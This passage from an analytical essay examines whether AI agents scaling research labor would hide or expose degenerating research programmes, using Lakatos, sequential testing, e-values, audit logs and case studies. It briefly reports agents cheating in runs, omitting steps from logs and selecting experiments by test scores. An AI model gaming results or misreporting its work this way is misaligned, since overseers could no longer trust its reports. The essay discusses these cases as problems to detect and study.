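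### Staying busy without luck

A programme can also look productive without any lucky confirmations. Meehl describes a "zealous and clever investigator" whose first experiment relies on a doubtful auxiliary hypothesis. When the prediction fails, he blames that hypothesis and tests it in a second experiment, which relies on further doubtful hypotheses, and so on. To an uncritical reader, his growing list of publications looks like an integrated research programme, but he has neither refuted nor supported any part of the original theory.

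Lakatos thought Carnap's inductive logic also degenerated, though it involved no experiments. Suppose that every problem a programme's workers solve raises two smaller ones. After ten rounds they have solved 1,023 problems and have 1,024 left to solve. Every one of their answers may be correct, so the success rate is 100% and no longer reveals anything wrong. A small group of people would never get through ten such rounds, and having to choose among the problems might lead them to ask what the work was for. People with enough agents could attempt every problem, so they would not have to choose.

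### Djajadikerta's "hypernormal science"

Alvin Djajadikerta, a neuroscientist by training who runs the company Evidentia Labs, made a related argument in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* (March 2026). He warns of "hypernormal science", in which researchers predict ever more accurately within current models but grow less able to ask new kinds of question. Because the predictions are accurate, comparing them with guesswork would not reveal this decline.

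Djajadikerta's main historical example is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London's 1849 outbreak. Farr found that mortality fell steadily with height above the Thames. The low districts were closer to the contaminated river, but Farr thought the cause was noxious air collecting in low places. Djajadikerta argues that an AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest, but could not have arrived at the idea of a waterborne microorganism, because nobody had recorded one. He makes the same point about centuries of breeders' records, from which a system might predict the size and colour of offspring without arriving at the idea of the gene.

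He also offers evidence from existing AI systems. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new materials in 2023, but most were known crystal structures with one element swapped for another. A model trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted orbits very accurately, yet researchers found no representation of gravity in it. Djajadikerta thinks systems that carry out a whole research project have little to judge their own ideas by except agreement with existing science, so they would rate a truly new way of framing a problem poorly. He cites a study of 41 million papers as an early sign that AI is narrowing research.

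Most of this evidence concerns models that learn to predict one fixed kind of data, whereas agents can ask for other data. An agent with Farr's map might have asked which company supplied each house with water, as the physician John Snow did in 1854 without knowing what in the water caused the disease. The point about how systems judge their own ideas does apply to agents, but Djajadikerta gives no measurement of it. The Navier–Stokes result, which came six months after his essay, doesn't count against him, because mathematicians had posed that question long before.

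Hypernormal science is also different from degeneration. If Farr's programme had kept predicting the course of new outbreaks correctly, it would have been progressive by Lakatos's test, even though its core was false. But it would have lacked a rival. Lakatos held that a theory does not count as falsified until a better one exists, and he urged scientists to propose rivals before the accepted theory runs into problems. If agents mark rival ideas down for disagreeing with accepted science, a programme could later stop producing new predictions and nobody would have anything better to compare it with, so hypernormal science could help hide degeneration.

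### Patchwork and the unified plan

Lakatos reserved the name "mature science" for work that follows a positive heuristic, and he thought a "patched up pattern of trial and error" was mostly worthless even when some of its predictions came true. Fifty lucky successes among a thousand guesses would probably be largely unrelated, so he would class them as ad hoc₃ and not count them as a programme's progress.

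This deals with undirected guessing, but people can tell agents to propose only fixes that the plan allows. Newton's plan allowed for unseen bodies, which people can imagine in any number of orbits. If a plan admits one guess in ten, a thousand guesses leave about five lucky successes instead of fifty, and ten times as much labor brings the number back to fifty. Workers may also rewrite the plan around whichever fixes worked, and Lakatos said that a "creative shift" in the positive heuristic sometimes pushes a degenerating programme forward again. He also didn't think unity was enough, since he considered Marxism unified.

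Meehl later proposed stricter conditions. According to *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary of his 1990 paper of the same name, a theory is worth rescuing if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions. The fix must also follow from the theory's core, and its own new predictions must pass new tests. Requiring precision makes lucky successes rarer. If guesses succeed once in 180 tries, a thousand of them yield five or six successes, and a chain of ten steps takes about 1,800 attempts instead of 200. More labor can still supply those attempts. Requiring a good record is less of a safeguard, since Newton's theory had already predicted Neptune when astronomers set out to look for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

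### The price of a test

Another reply is that a prediction can't count as a success, even a lucky one, until somebody tests it. The physicist in Lakatos's planet story needed a telescope and two satellites. If the world's observatories can test twenty such predictions a year, and guesses succeed 5% of the time, there will be about one lucky success a year, whether agents have proposed twenty fixes or a million. More theorizing alone does not produce the fifty successes. For sciences that depend on slow or expensive experiments, this reply seems to deserve more weight than the appeal to a plan.

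This point has less force when the test is itself a computation. In experiments whose subjects are AI models, a researcher can easily vary the model, the prompt wording and the random settings. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that searching among these variations may become "routine and largely invisible". The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues studied also needed no new observations, because the data were already in the folder.

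Even when tests are expensive, workers can choose to test the predictions most likely to hold whether or not the core is true, such as that one group will score higher than another. With a thousand fixes and money for twenty tests, they would get about ten successes if each prediction had Meehl's one-half chance of holding. The other 980 fixes would go untested but would still make the programme theoretically progressive, and its defenders could cite their predictions for as long as nobody could afford to test them.

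## The argument that more labor exposes degeneration sooner

Agents that produce lucky successes quickly also produce failures quickly, and a programme that runs on guesswork has many more failures than successes. Anyone who could see all of its results would soon notice. So scaled research labor might expose degeneration instead of hiding it, provided that four things hold:

1. The number of tests grows with the amount of labor.
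2. Somebody records every result, including the failures.
3. A programme's good ideas run out sooner when more workers look for them.
4. Rival programmes get extra labor too.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a referee wants to know whether a programme is guesswork, in which case 5% of its new predictions come true, or sound, in which case 30% do. She starts at even odds and revises them after every test. Predictions fail 95% of the time if the programme is guesswork and 70% of the time if it is sound, so each failure multiplies the odds of guesswork by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Each success multiplies them by 0.05/0.30, or one sixth. She stops when the odds of guesswork reach 20 to 1.

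Ten failures in a row are enough, and a guessing programme starts with such a run about 60% of the time. A success cancels almost six failures, so a programme with one early lucky hit usually takes 17 tests. To find the average, it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply odds. If the programme really is guessing, each test adds on average

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.70) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30) ≈ 0.20

to the logarithm of the odds, in units called nats. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0, so she needs about 3.0/0.20 = 15 tests. The statistician Abraham Wald founded this kind of sequential testing in 1945, according to *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025). *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to divide the evidence required by the average evidence per test.

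At 100 tests a week, 15 tests take about a day. At two experiments a year they take seven and a half years, however many agents are proposing fixes in the meantime. The answer also depends on how far apart the two success rates are:

| Success rate by luck | Success rate if sound | Average tests needed | At 100 a week | At two a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 15 | 1 day | 7.5 years |
| 50% | 60% | 150 | 10 days | 75 years |
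| 5% | 90% | 2 | a few hours | 1 year |

The middle row resembles the fields that Meehl complained about, where half of a worthless theory's predictions come true. If tests there are slow, nobody will expose a bad programme within a working lifetime. The last row describes predictions that a sound programme makes with confidence and that rarely come true by luck, such as Neptune's position. Agents could therefore expose bad programmes sooner, even where tests are scarce, by looking for the few predictions most worth testing. But a programme's own workers may prefer safer predictions.

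The referee's method can also fail to reach a verdict, because it considers only two possible success rates. If the true rate is about 14.6%, successes and failures cancel out on average and the odds fluctuate without settling. Slightly above that rate, the odds drift towards the verdict that the programme is sound, even though it succeeds only about half as often as a sound programme should.

### Which fields have cheap tests

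In most sciences, generating ideas has become easier much faster than testing them has. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls this the validation bottleneck. One of its examples is the work of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team had spent nearly ten years finding out how certain drug-resistant bacteria pass on their resistance. Before the team had published its result, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's research agent. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, with the team's own at the top. According to the essay, having that hypothesis at the start would have saved the team years. They would still have needed experiments to tell it from the other four.

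Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two candidates from his own reading, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Co-Scientist could have suggested 300 drugs almost as easily, but somebody would then have had to grow cells and run tests for all of them.

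If laboratory work takes nine tenths of the time needed for a test, then agents that did all the desk work instantly would raise the number of tests by only a ninth. Laboratories run by robots could help more, but Google DeepMind concedes that they suit only some fields, are expensive and are at an early stage. Cells also still need time to grow, and chemicals need time to react. The company is investing in such laboratories and uses the essay to ask governments to fund more of them, so it has some interest in describing the bottleneck as serious. But it also builds research agents, so it has little reason to understate what they can do alone.

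The essay names mathematics and computer science as the usual exceptions. Computer science matters more here because researchers can test an empirical claim, such as that a method trains better models, by running code, whereas a mathematical proof tests no claim about the world. The parts of biology and the social sciences where the data already exist come close, since an agent only has to analyse the data.

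Even these tests are less plentiful than they look, partly because their results are noisy. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that it would take between 39 and 113 runs of each coding agent it compared to tell apart those using the same model. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an agent training a small language model to follow instructions better seemed to have raised its score from 0.47 to 0.52, but the full test of 541 prompts showed no gain. In this case extra testing exposed the error, as the argument from exposure implies it should.

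The other limit is that fresh test material runs out. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports the results of all 5,024 runs in a series of experiments on small coding agents. Three modified agents had scored better than the original in a first round of tests. On new tasks, two of them did slightly worse than the original, and the third gained 4.1 percentage points but failed a check across different code repositories. Without the new tasks, all three might have been mistaken for improvements. By the end, however, the researchers had used almost all of their validated tasks.

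Data already used to choose a candidate cannot also give it a fair test. Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, simulated a search in which no candidate was truly better than the model it was meant to replace. When the search fixed each candidate before looking at the test data, a candidate passed about 0.05% of the time. When it used the test data to choose the best of 64 variants, 3.8% passed, about 73 times as many. Testing the chosen variants on fresh data instead brought the rate back down to 0.06%. Agents can therefore multiply the number of runs, but the number of valid tests grows only as fast as somebody supplies data that nobody has tuned on.

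### Bets against a hypothesis

When tests are easy to run, researchers are tempted to keep checking the results and stop once they look good. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates a school district that compares pupils who use a reading app with pupils who do not. The app has no effect. The district looks at the results after every ten pupils in each group, up to 1,000, and declares success the first time the result is significant at the 5% level. It wrongly declares success in 37.6% of the simulated studies.

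Statisticians developed e-values to make such checking safe. Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. The money he ends up with is an e-value. Formally, an e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is true and the gambler bets again after each new observation, the chance that his money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. He can therefore check the results as often as he likes, and stop at any time, without raising that risk.

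The referee's odds are an e-value of this kind, in which she bets against the hypothesis that the programme is sound. If 30% of its predictions really do come true, the next test multiplies her money on average by

0.30 × (0.05/0.30) + 0.70 × (0.95/0.70) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1

so the game is fair. She will wrongly condemn a sound programme at most 5% of the time, however long she watches it. The price of this freedom is that it can take longer to detect a real effect. In a second simulation, in which the app did work, e-values had detected the effect in 21% of studies by the time each group had 200 pupils. A single test planned for that size detects it in 52%.

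Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built this idea into a system called POPPER, after the philosopher. It takes a hypothesis in ordinary words, such as that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. One agent proposes an experiment on some measurable consequence. It sees only descriptions of the available datasets, so it can't choose an experiment by its result. A checker discards experiments with too little bearing on the hypothesis. A second agent then analyses the data and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no effect. The system turns each p-value p into an e-value by the formula

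e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 10, for a 10% risk of error.

In the ZAP70 example, the first experiment found nothing (p = 1) and the product fell to 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and after the fourth (p = 0.00047) the product reached 30.78, well past the threshold. Huang and colleagues write that the system records a failed attempt and moves on. Their figures fit the formula, with κ = ½, only if the failed attempt was counted as p = 1, which halves the product. This seems safer, since otherwise an agent could discard an unfavorable experiment as a failed attempt without lowering the product.

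Huang and colleagues measured false acceptances by scrambling the columns of their datasets so that no real relationships remained. POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the hypotheses it tested on these data, against a target of 10%. Without the relevance checker it accepted 13% in one collection and 30% or more in the other two. On the original data it accepted 58% to 64% of the hypotheses thought to be true. Nine biostatisticians and computational biologists did about as well on one of the collections but took almost ten times as long. These results come from 2024 models. A weaker model in the same role accepted 78% of the false hypotheses on the collection the human experts worked on, so the guarantee depends on competent agents.

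The guarantee also assumes that every experiment tests something that could not happen if the main hypothesis were false, which Duhem would have questioned. For example, ZAP70 and many genes of the interleukin-2 pathway are active in the same immune cells, so their activity might well be correlated across tissues even if ZAP70 regulated nothing. The checker has to catch such cases by judgment. Three of the researchers rated a sample of proposed experiments and thought 77% were strongly relevant to the hypothesis, whereas the checker had passed 85%.

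Despite its name, POPPER is designed to refute the claim that there is no effect, not the hypothesis that researchers care about. If POPPER fails to refute that claim, the researchers' hypothesis remains unvalidated, and the programme that produced it can propose another.

A programme with enough labor will propose many hypotheses. If each test has a 10% risk of accepting a worthless hypothesis, testing 1,000 worthless hypotheses could yield 100 acceptances. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) points out that POPPER tests one hypothesis at a time, and that other methods are needed to limit the share of false findings across many tests. In Guo's simulations, a search that used a sound test without such a correction had a 99.9% chance of adopting at least one of 500 candidates, none of which was a real improvement.

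*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes software that treats the tolerated error as a budget. The software will not run a test without deducting from this budget, and each discovery adds some back, so a programme that discovers little must meet ever stricter standards. In one illustration, a p-value of 0.048 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 but fails the threshold of about 0.0025 that the budget allows. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, about 1% of the discoveries reported under this system were false, compared with 41% when every test used the usual threshold.

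### Records that keep the failures

All these methods assume a record of what happened, and a finished paper is a poor one. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that carry out research from idea to paper. Both chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the test data, which makes the reported scores too high. An AI auditor given only the paper could tell flawed work from sound work 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it was given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time.

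Agents can at least supply such logs. Shi and colleagues call them the first researchers whose whole working process is recorded, since even a careful laboratory notebook captures only part of a person's reasoning. But a log of thousands of steps is hard to read, so several groups have tried to give logs more structure. In tests of *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), auditing agents found errors in research claims more accurately when they used its linked records than when they used the records of other research agents.

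Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) go further with the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. An agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with an estimate of the probability that it is true, and may change the estimate only by attaching evidence. The agent may mark a hypothesis as supported when the estimate is 0.8 or above and as refuted when it is 0.2 or below. It must give a reason for shelving a hypothesis that it cannot test further. Each log entry carries a code computed from the previous entry, so nobody can alter an old one without being detected.

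The registry also records which hypotheses descend from which, so a reader can see the series of theories. This is close to what Lakatos's standard requires, since he judged theories as a series. In one run, the agent tried to explain which crystal structures a family of compounds takes in a computer model of atomic forces. It proposed a textbook electronic mechanism at 0.50, and the evidence brought this down to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. Finally, it turned to a different electronic effect, which became part of its final rule. A paper would probably have reported only that rule and left out the two failed attempts.

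Takahara and Mizoguchi ran the protocol on three such problems. In each, the agent ended with a general rule that correctly predicted structures it had not examined when it formed the rule. An agent with the same model and tools but no registry spent 83% of its recorded research steps on tests and never explicitly revised a belief. The comparison used only three runs of each agent. All the evidence came from computer models of materials, so whether the rules hold for real crystals is not yet known.

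In *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026), the record is a program that lists claims, the evidence for them and known objections. A checker marks each claim as justified, defeated, contested or lacking complete support. An experiment in which an effect vanished can be listed as an objection to the claim that the effect exists. But the checker evaluates only what people or agents have declared and cannot verify whether a measurement is accurate. The protocol has a similar weakness, because the agent itself certifies that its evidence is good enough to count.

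### Attempts outside the record

A log can't show an attempt that nobody recorded. Shi and colleagues' program for reading agents' logs caught ten of the eleven runs in which auditors had found cheating. It missed the other because the log didn't include the script that prepared the training data. In one run of the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol with a weaker model, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses. Making a log tamper-proof doesn't prevent these omissions, and it wouldn't stop a sponsor from running twenty agents, each with its own registry, and publishing only one of the registries.

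The referee's calculation is sensitive to missing failures. If a guessing programme logs all its successes but loses about seven in ten of its failures, its recorded success rate rises from 5% to 14.6%, the point at which her odds stop moving in either direction. If it loses almost nine in ten, its recorded success rate matches that of a sound programme. The loss need not be deliberate. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) keeps the records of runs that crash, because losing the difficult runs can make a benchmark seem to improve.

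Failed experiments are easiest to hide in fields where experiments are easiest to run in large numbers, so the two conditions about tests and records are hard to meet together. Nobody can launch a satellite unnoticed, and an observatory has records of who used its telescope and when, but an agent can run an experiment in software and delete it within seconds. The best safeguard may be for the supplier of computing power to keep the log, since it could compare the hours that a group of agents used with the experiments they reported. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing agents' full reasoning, data and code, at least temporarily, so that others can search them for incompetence or fraud.

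### Using up the plan

More labor could also expose a programme by using up its good ideas sooner. Suppose a programme's plan contains 100 good ideas, and each attempt lands on one of them at random. The first 100 attempts turn up about 63 different ideas, the next 100 add 23, and the 100 after that add fewer than nine. A small group making 20 attempts a year would need fifteen years to see this decline in new predictions, while a thousand agents could see it in an afternoon.

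Shi and colleagues found something similar in a chip-design task, where the fourth and later tries of an idea made up 36% of the experiments but brought only 10% of the real improvement. These later tries succeeded about as often as the earlier ones, so the decline showed in the size of the gains, not in the success rate. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. These tasks lasted hours or days and involved no hard core, but a programme whose workers keep returning to the same few ideas would presumably show the same pattern.

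Agents built on the same model have read the same literature and may produce much the same ideas. When they run out, it is harder to tell whether the programme is exhausted or only the agents' ideas are. A creative shift in the programme's plan, of the kind Lakatos allowed for, might still revive it.

Prout's followers show how misleading exhaustion can be. With 10,000 agents and enough laboratories, they might have tried every chemical method of purification within a few years of 1815. None would have worked, since chemistry could not separate the atoms concerned. They would have reached Stas's mistaken verdict a generation earlier. The extra labor might have led somebody to question chemical separation itself, or everybody to give up. The programme would also have failed a sequential test, which measures only how a programme has done so far.

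### Labor for rivals

On Lakatos's view, only a better rival can bring down a programme, however bad its record. Exposure therefore also depends on how the rivals develop. Young programmes start at a disadvantage because researchers have yet to work out most of their consequences. Newton, for example, needed more than a decade for the mathematics of one step in his plan.

Cheap labor could shorten that wait considerably. Suppose a rival needs fifty years of one person's desk work before it yields predictions anyone would want to test. At 2,000 hours a year and $17 an hour, the rate for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, this work would cost $1.7 million, assuming an agent accomplishes as much in an hour as a person. A single grant could pay for it, whereas a young programme would struggle to recruit people for fifty years' work on an unpopular idea. Google DeepMind likewise expects that agents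 could help small teams pursue ambitious ideas.

The rival would not need as much labor as the incumbent. If an incumbent with 100 workers and a rival with five both grow a hundredfold, the incumbent is still twenty times as large. But it may have used up its best ideas, while 500 workers may be enough to develop the rival properly. The rival's agents, unlike the incumbent's, would also have a good reason to look for experiments on which the two programmes disagree sharply, which settle a question in a few tests.

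On the other hand, the labor may go mostly to the incumbent programme. It has the datasets, the software and a long list of known anomalies, each of which makes a clear task for an agent. "Remove this discrepancy" is easier to specify and check than "develop a different view of the subject". A Google DeepMind essay warns that agents tuned for caution can drift towards "the safe and the known", while those tuned for originality are more likely to go astray. Funding may also favour the incumbent. Because agents can now write a persuasive grant application for anyone, some people want funders to rely more on applicants' track records. The essay notes that this could favour experienced researchers, and a young rival programme has few of them.

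A rival with plenty of agents still has to get its predictions tested. By the referee's method, a sound programme needs about a dozen tests on average to show, at odds of 20 to 1, that it is not guessing. If a field can run twenty tests a year and the incumbent gets nineteen of them, the rival will need about twelve years. More agents would not shorten this much unless they found sharper predictions to test, but getting five of the twenty tests each year would cut it to between two and three years.

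## What large and AI-assisted research fields show

Some fields had plenty of research labor long before AI agents could supply it. Their histories offer evidence for both arguments, though human researchers did nearly all the work.

### Candidate genes for depression

Twin studies attribute about 37% of the variation in people's risk of depression to their genes. In the 1990s, geneticists could afford to read only a few places in the genome, so they picked "candidate genes" that seemed biologically relevant. The most popular was SLC6A4, which affects how nerve cells handle the signalling chemical serotonin. One stretch of it, 5-HTTLPR, has a short and a long version that are easy to tell apart.

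Early studies linked certain gene variants to depression, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) describes how defenders of these links responded. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with the short version of 5-HTTLPR, a variable region of the serotonin transporter gene. Other researchers suggested that different variants of the same genes were responsible. When larger studies also failed to find the effects, defenders argued that those studies had measured depression crudely or had not taken people's circumstances into account.

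In Lakatos's terms, the hard core was that a few genes with a known role in the brain have sizeable effects on depression, and each of these responses changed the protective belt. Caspi's hypothesis predicted a pattern that the earlier hypothesis did not, so it was not ad hoc₁. His team's data showed the predicted pattern. The paper proposing the hypothesis had more than 8,000 citations by 2018.

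The programme was also very productive. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2013 search returned more than 1,500 articles on genetic associations with depression, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes. A review of 103 studies of gene-environment interactions, published from 2000 to 2009, found positive results in 65% of them. The median study had 345 participants. Of the first reports of an effect, 96% were significant, compared with only 27% of replication attempts. A 27% success rate would still have misled the referee in the sequential test described earlier, because her odds drift towards "sound" at any rate above about 14.6%.

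Border and colleagues selected 18 genes, each studied in at least ten articles on depression. They preregistered their main analysis plan and used data on 621,214 people, with between 62,138 and 443,264 in each sample. For 16 of the genes, they tested the most studied variant against eight measures of depression, which made 128 tests. They ran another 512 tests for interactions with trauma, poverty and other stresses. At their significance threshold (0.05/16, or about 0.003), chance alone would produce about 0.4 significant results in the 128 tests and 1.6 in the 512. They found one in the 128 and none in the 512. In the one significant result, each copy of a variant lowered the score for current severity by 1.7%.

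As a set, the 18 genes were no more closely related to depression than other genes were. To test the excuse that crude measurement had hidden the effects, the team ran simulations that replaced half of all diagnoses and half of all reports of trauma with coin tosses. A sample of this size would still almost always have detected effects large enough for the small studies to find. The real data were good enough to show that childhood trauma raises the odds of depression by about two thirds, but this effect did not depend on 5-HTTLPR.

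So for about 25 years, extra labor helped to hide the failure. More studies of the same kind would not have exposed it. In the largest study of depression then available, the strongest single variant raises the odds of depression by only 4.4%, and a study needs about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. I calculate from those figures that a study of 345 people would detect it about 6% of the time, compared with the 5% of the time that luck alone would give a positive result.

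A different kind of test exposed it. In a genome-wide association study, researchers check millions of variants without choosing among them in advance, and they demand much stronger evidence for each. This became possible once reading genomes was cheap and hundreds of thousands of volunteers had given samples. *Genome-wide association study of depression phenotypes in UK Biobank* reports 17 regions of the genome linked to depression in 322,580 people, and the direction of their effects held up in an independent sample. Border and colleagues tried to replicate the 16 strongest results from another such study and replicated three. They had expected to replicate between two and seven because the effects were so small. Lakatos thought a failing programme could be rejected only once it had a better rival, and by then candidate-gene research had one.

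Even so, some researchers continued to study candidate genes for depression. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) covers studies published between 2012 and 2019. A more recent review, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, still discusses interactions between candidate genes and exercise, though it cautions that a large, reliable effect from one common variant is unlikely.

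### A numerical threshold for degeneration

Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, uses candidate genes to illustrate a numerical test for degenerating programmes. The test starts from the share of hypotheses that are true when researchers decide to test them, written π. A study's leverage, Λ, is its chance of detecting a true effect divided by its chance of reporting a false one. Of the significant findings, the share that are true is

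PPV = πΛ / (πΛ + 1 − π)

Suppose the next round of studies builds on these findings. If a finding is true, a follow-up hypothesis based on it is true with probability π_c. If the finding is false, so is the follow-up. The new π is therefore PPV × π_c, and the calculation starts again. Pollanen calls the product π_cΛ the progress ratio and proves that the share of true findings falls towards zero, round after round, if

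π_cΛ ≤ 1

Above that threshold, the share settles at (π_cΛ − 1) / (π_c(Λ − 1)).

For candidate genes, Pollanen assumes a leverage of 7, which studies would have if, for example, they detected 35% of true effects and reported 5% of false ones as true. With π_c at 0.10, the progress ratio is 0.7. If 2% of the first hypotheses are true, 12.5% of the first round's findings are true, and the share falls to 8.1%, 5.4% and 3.7% in the next three rounds.

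These inputs are illustrative, not measured, and the verdict is sensitive to them. Elsewhere in the paper, Pollanen gives the same field a leverage of 10, which puts the progress ratio at the threshold. With that leverage and a π_c of 0.15 instead of 0.10, the ratio would be 1.5, and the share of true findings would settle at about 37%. The evidence that candidate-gene research failed comes from the large samples, not from this formula.

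The formula is more useful for showing how extra labor affects progress. The number of studies does not appear in it, so a thousand times as many studies of the same quality would only take a field through the rounds faster. But researchers can use labor in ways that change Λ. Suppose they try up to twenty independent analyses of each dataset and publish the first that finds an effect. The chance of reporting a false effect rises from 5% to 64%, while the chance of detecting a true one rises to almost 100%, so Λ falls from 7 to about 1.6. If they instead accept a finding only when two independent studies both support it, Λ rises to 7 × 7 = 49, and the progress ratio rises from 0.7 to 4.9.

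Pollanen acknowledges that the threshold covers only the reliability of findings. It leaves out whether a programme's theory has stopped developing, whether its workers adjust auxiliary hypotheses after the fact, and whether its predictions are novel. In the fields Meehl described, almost any two groups really differ, so most statistically significant differences are true findings. A programme in such a field could have a high progress ratio even if its theory explained nothing.

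### The 750 GeV bump

On 15 December 2015, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider announced that two experiments, ATLAS and CMS, had recorded slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined energy of about 750 GeV. A new particle about six times as heavy as the Higgs boson could have produced the extra pairs. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, contains no such particle.

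Theorists had written ten papers about the bump by the next day, 101 by Christmas and 411 by 1 June. They proposed many different particles, and often worked out what else should appear in the collider's data if they were right. In August the two teams presented a much larger set of new data, which did not show the bump.

Particle physicists call such a rush of papers ambulance chasing. Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, modelled it while this one was still going on. He assumed that the number of papers each day is random, with an average that falls as interest fades and unexplored ideas run out. If the average falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of days since the announcement, the expected total after T days is

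N(T) = a × H(bT)

where H(n) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, and a and b are adjustable. In a second version, the average falls exponentially and the total levels off. Backović fitted both to nine bursts, including the one that followed a 2011 report of neutrinos travelling faster than light. Both fitted well overall, but the first was better at forecasting.

From the first 50 days of data on the 750 GeV bump, Backović predicted 271 papers by 1 June, give or take 33. The count was 411, which exceeded his forecast by more than four times that margin. The miss does not refute his model outright, because people may have counted the papers somewhat differently and he had assumed no important announcement in the meantime. But it illustrates Worrall's point about adjustable constants, since fitting nine past bursts was much easier than predicting the next stage of one.

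Five of the nine bursts approached roughly the same total, and Backović suspected that the limited number of particle physicists was part of the reason. If so, agents could make such bursts far larger.

The hundreds of papers did not hide the bump's weakness, however, because the collider was soon going to collect the data for a decisive test no matter how many papers theorists wrote. Physicists also required a signal so strong that chance would produce it less than once in three million tries before they would call it a discovery. The ATLAS signal looked strong at 750 GeV, but chance would produce a bump that strong somewhere in the range of energies searched about once in fifty tries. This case supports the reply that new theories cannot add lucky successes faster than somebody tests them, though it would have gone differently if the next collider run had been thirty years away.

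### Waiting for an experiment

Some programmes in fundamental physics do face waits of that length. By a strict reading of Lakatos, they look like degenerating programmes, because nobody has confirmed their new predictions. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, defends them by proposing a third, neutral category. A programme is stagnant, and not degenerating, if it meets four conditions:

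- Its own workers regard the lack of confirmed predictions as a problem.
- It has no promising rival.
- Outside limits, such as the cost or feasibility of experiments, hold it back, and not a fault in its ideas.
- It is too important to abandon, which continued funding and many young researchers may indicate.

Branahl thinks these conditions describe much of fundamental physics today. He refuses to set a common time limit for progress, since researchers cannot know how hard a problem is until they have solved it. Lakatos once used "stagnating" to mean degenerating, but Branahl argues that patience with a programme in this position fits Lakatos's aims.

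The third condition is the hardest to apply. A theory remains unconfirmed, whether it is true or false, when nobody can build the instrument that would test it. Branahl excludes programmes held back by a bad theory's wrong predictions, but physicists may need the missing experiment to identify those programmes.

Scaled research labor would also affect two of the conditions. With cheap agents, a programme could have thousands of active workers without being any more important, so its size would be weaker evidence of its value. Agents might also develop a rival, and the older programme would then no longer count as stagnant. Researchers would learn something useful from the extra labor even without a new experiment, but only if somebody directed it at a rival.

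### Attention in crowded fields

A rival also needs people to notice it. Chu and Evans argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) that this becomes harder as a field grows, because overloaded readers judge new papers by their relation to famous ones, and new ideas that arrive too quickly crowd one another out. They tested this by analysing 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects.

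They estimated how citation patterns vary with the number of papers that a field publishes in a year:

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| Typical time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | under 1 year |

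A paper counts as disruptive here if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. The last row covers only papers that reach the top, and fewer papers do so in large fields. Those that do rise almost at once, so a new idea has little chance to gain readers gradually.

Chu and Evans cannot rule out other causes. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they consider whether fields settle on a fruitful set of ideas as they mature and then grow because of it. They still find an effect of field size after allowing for time. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) calls their explanation plausible. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) agrees, but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily check for itself, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR and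 deep learning.

A list of leading papers can stay stable even in a progressive programme, which has good reason to keep its central ideas, and researchers may keep citing a paper because its method works. But if a programme starts to degenerate in a very large field, a better rival may go unread for longer. This supports the argument that labor hides degeneration, at least while people do the reading. Agents could read more. At ten minutes per paper and the earlier rate of $17 an hour, reading 100,000 papers would cost about $280,000, though the agents might not recognise an important new idea among them.

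### After a star scientist dies

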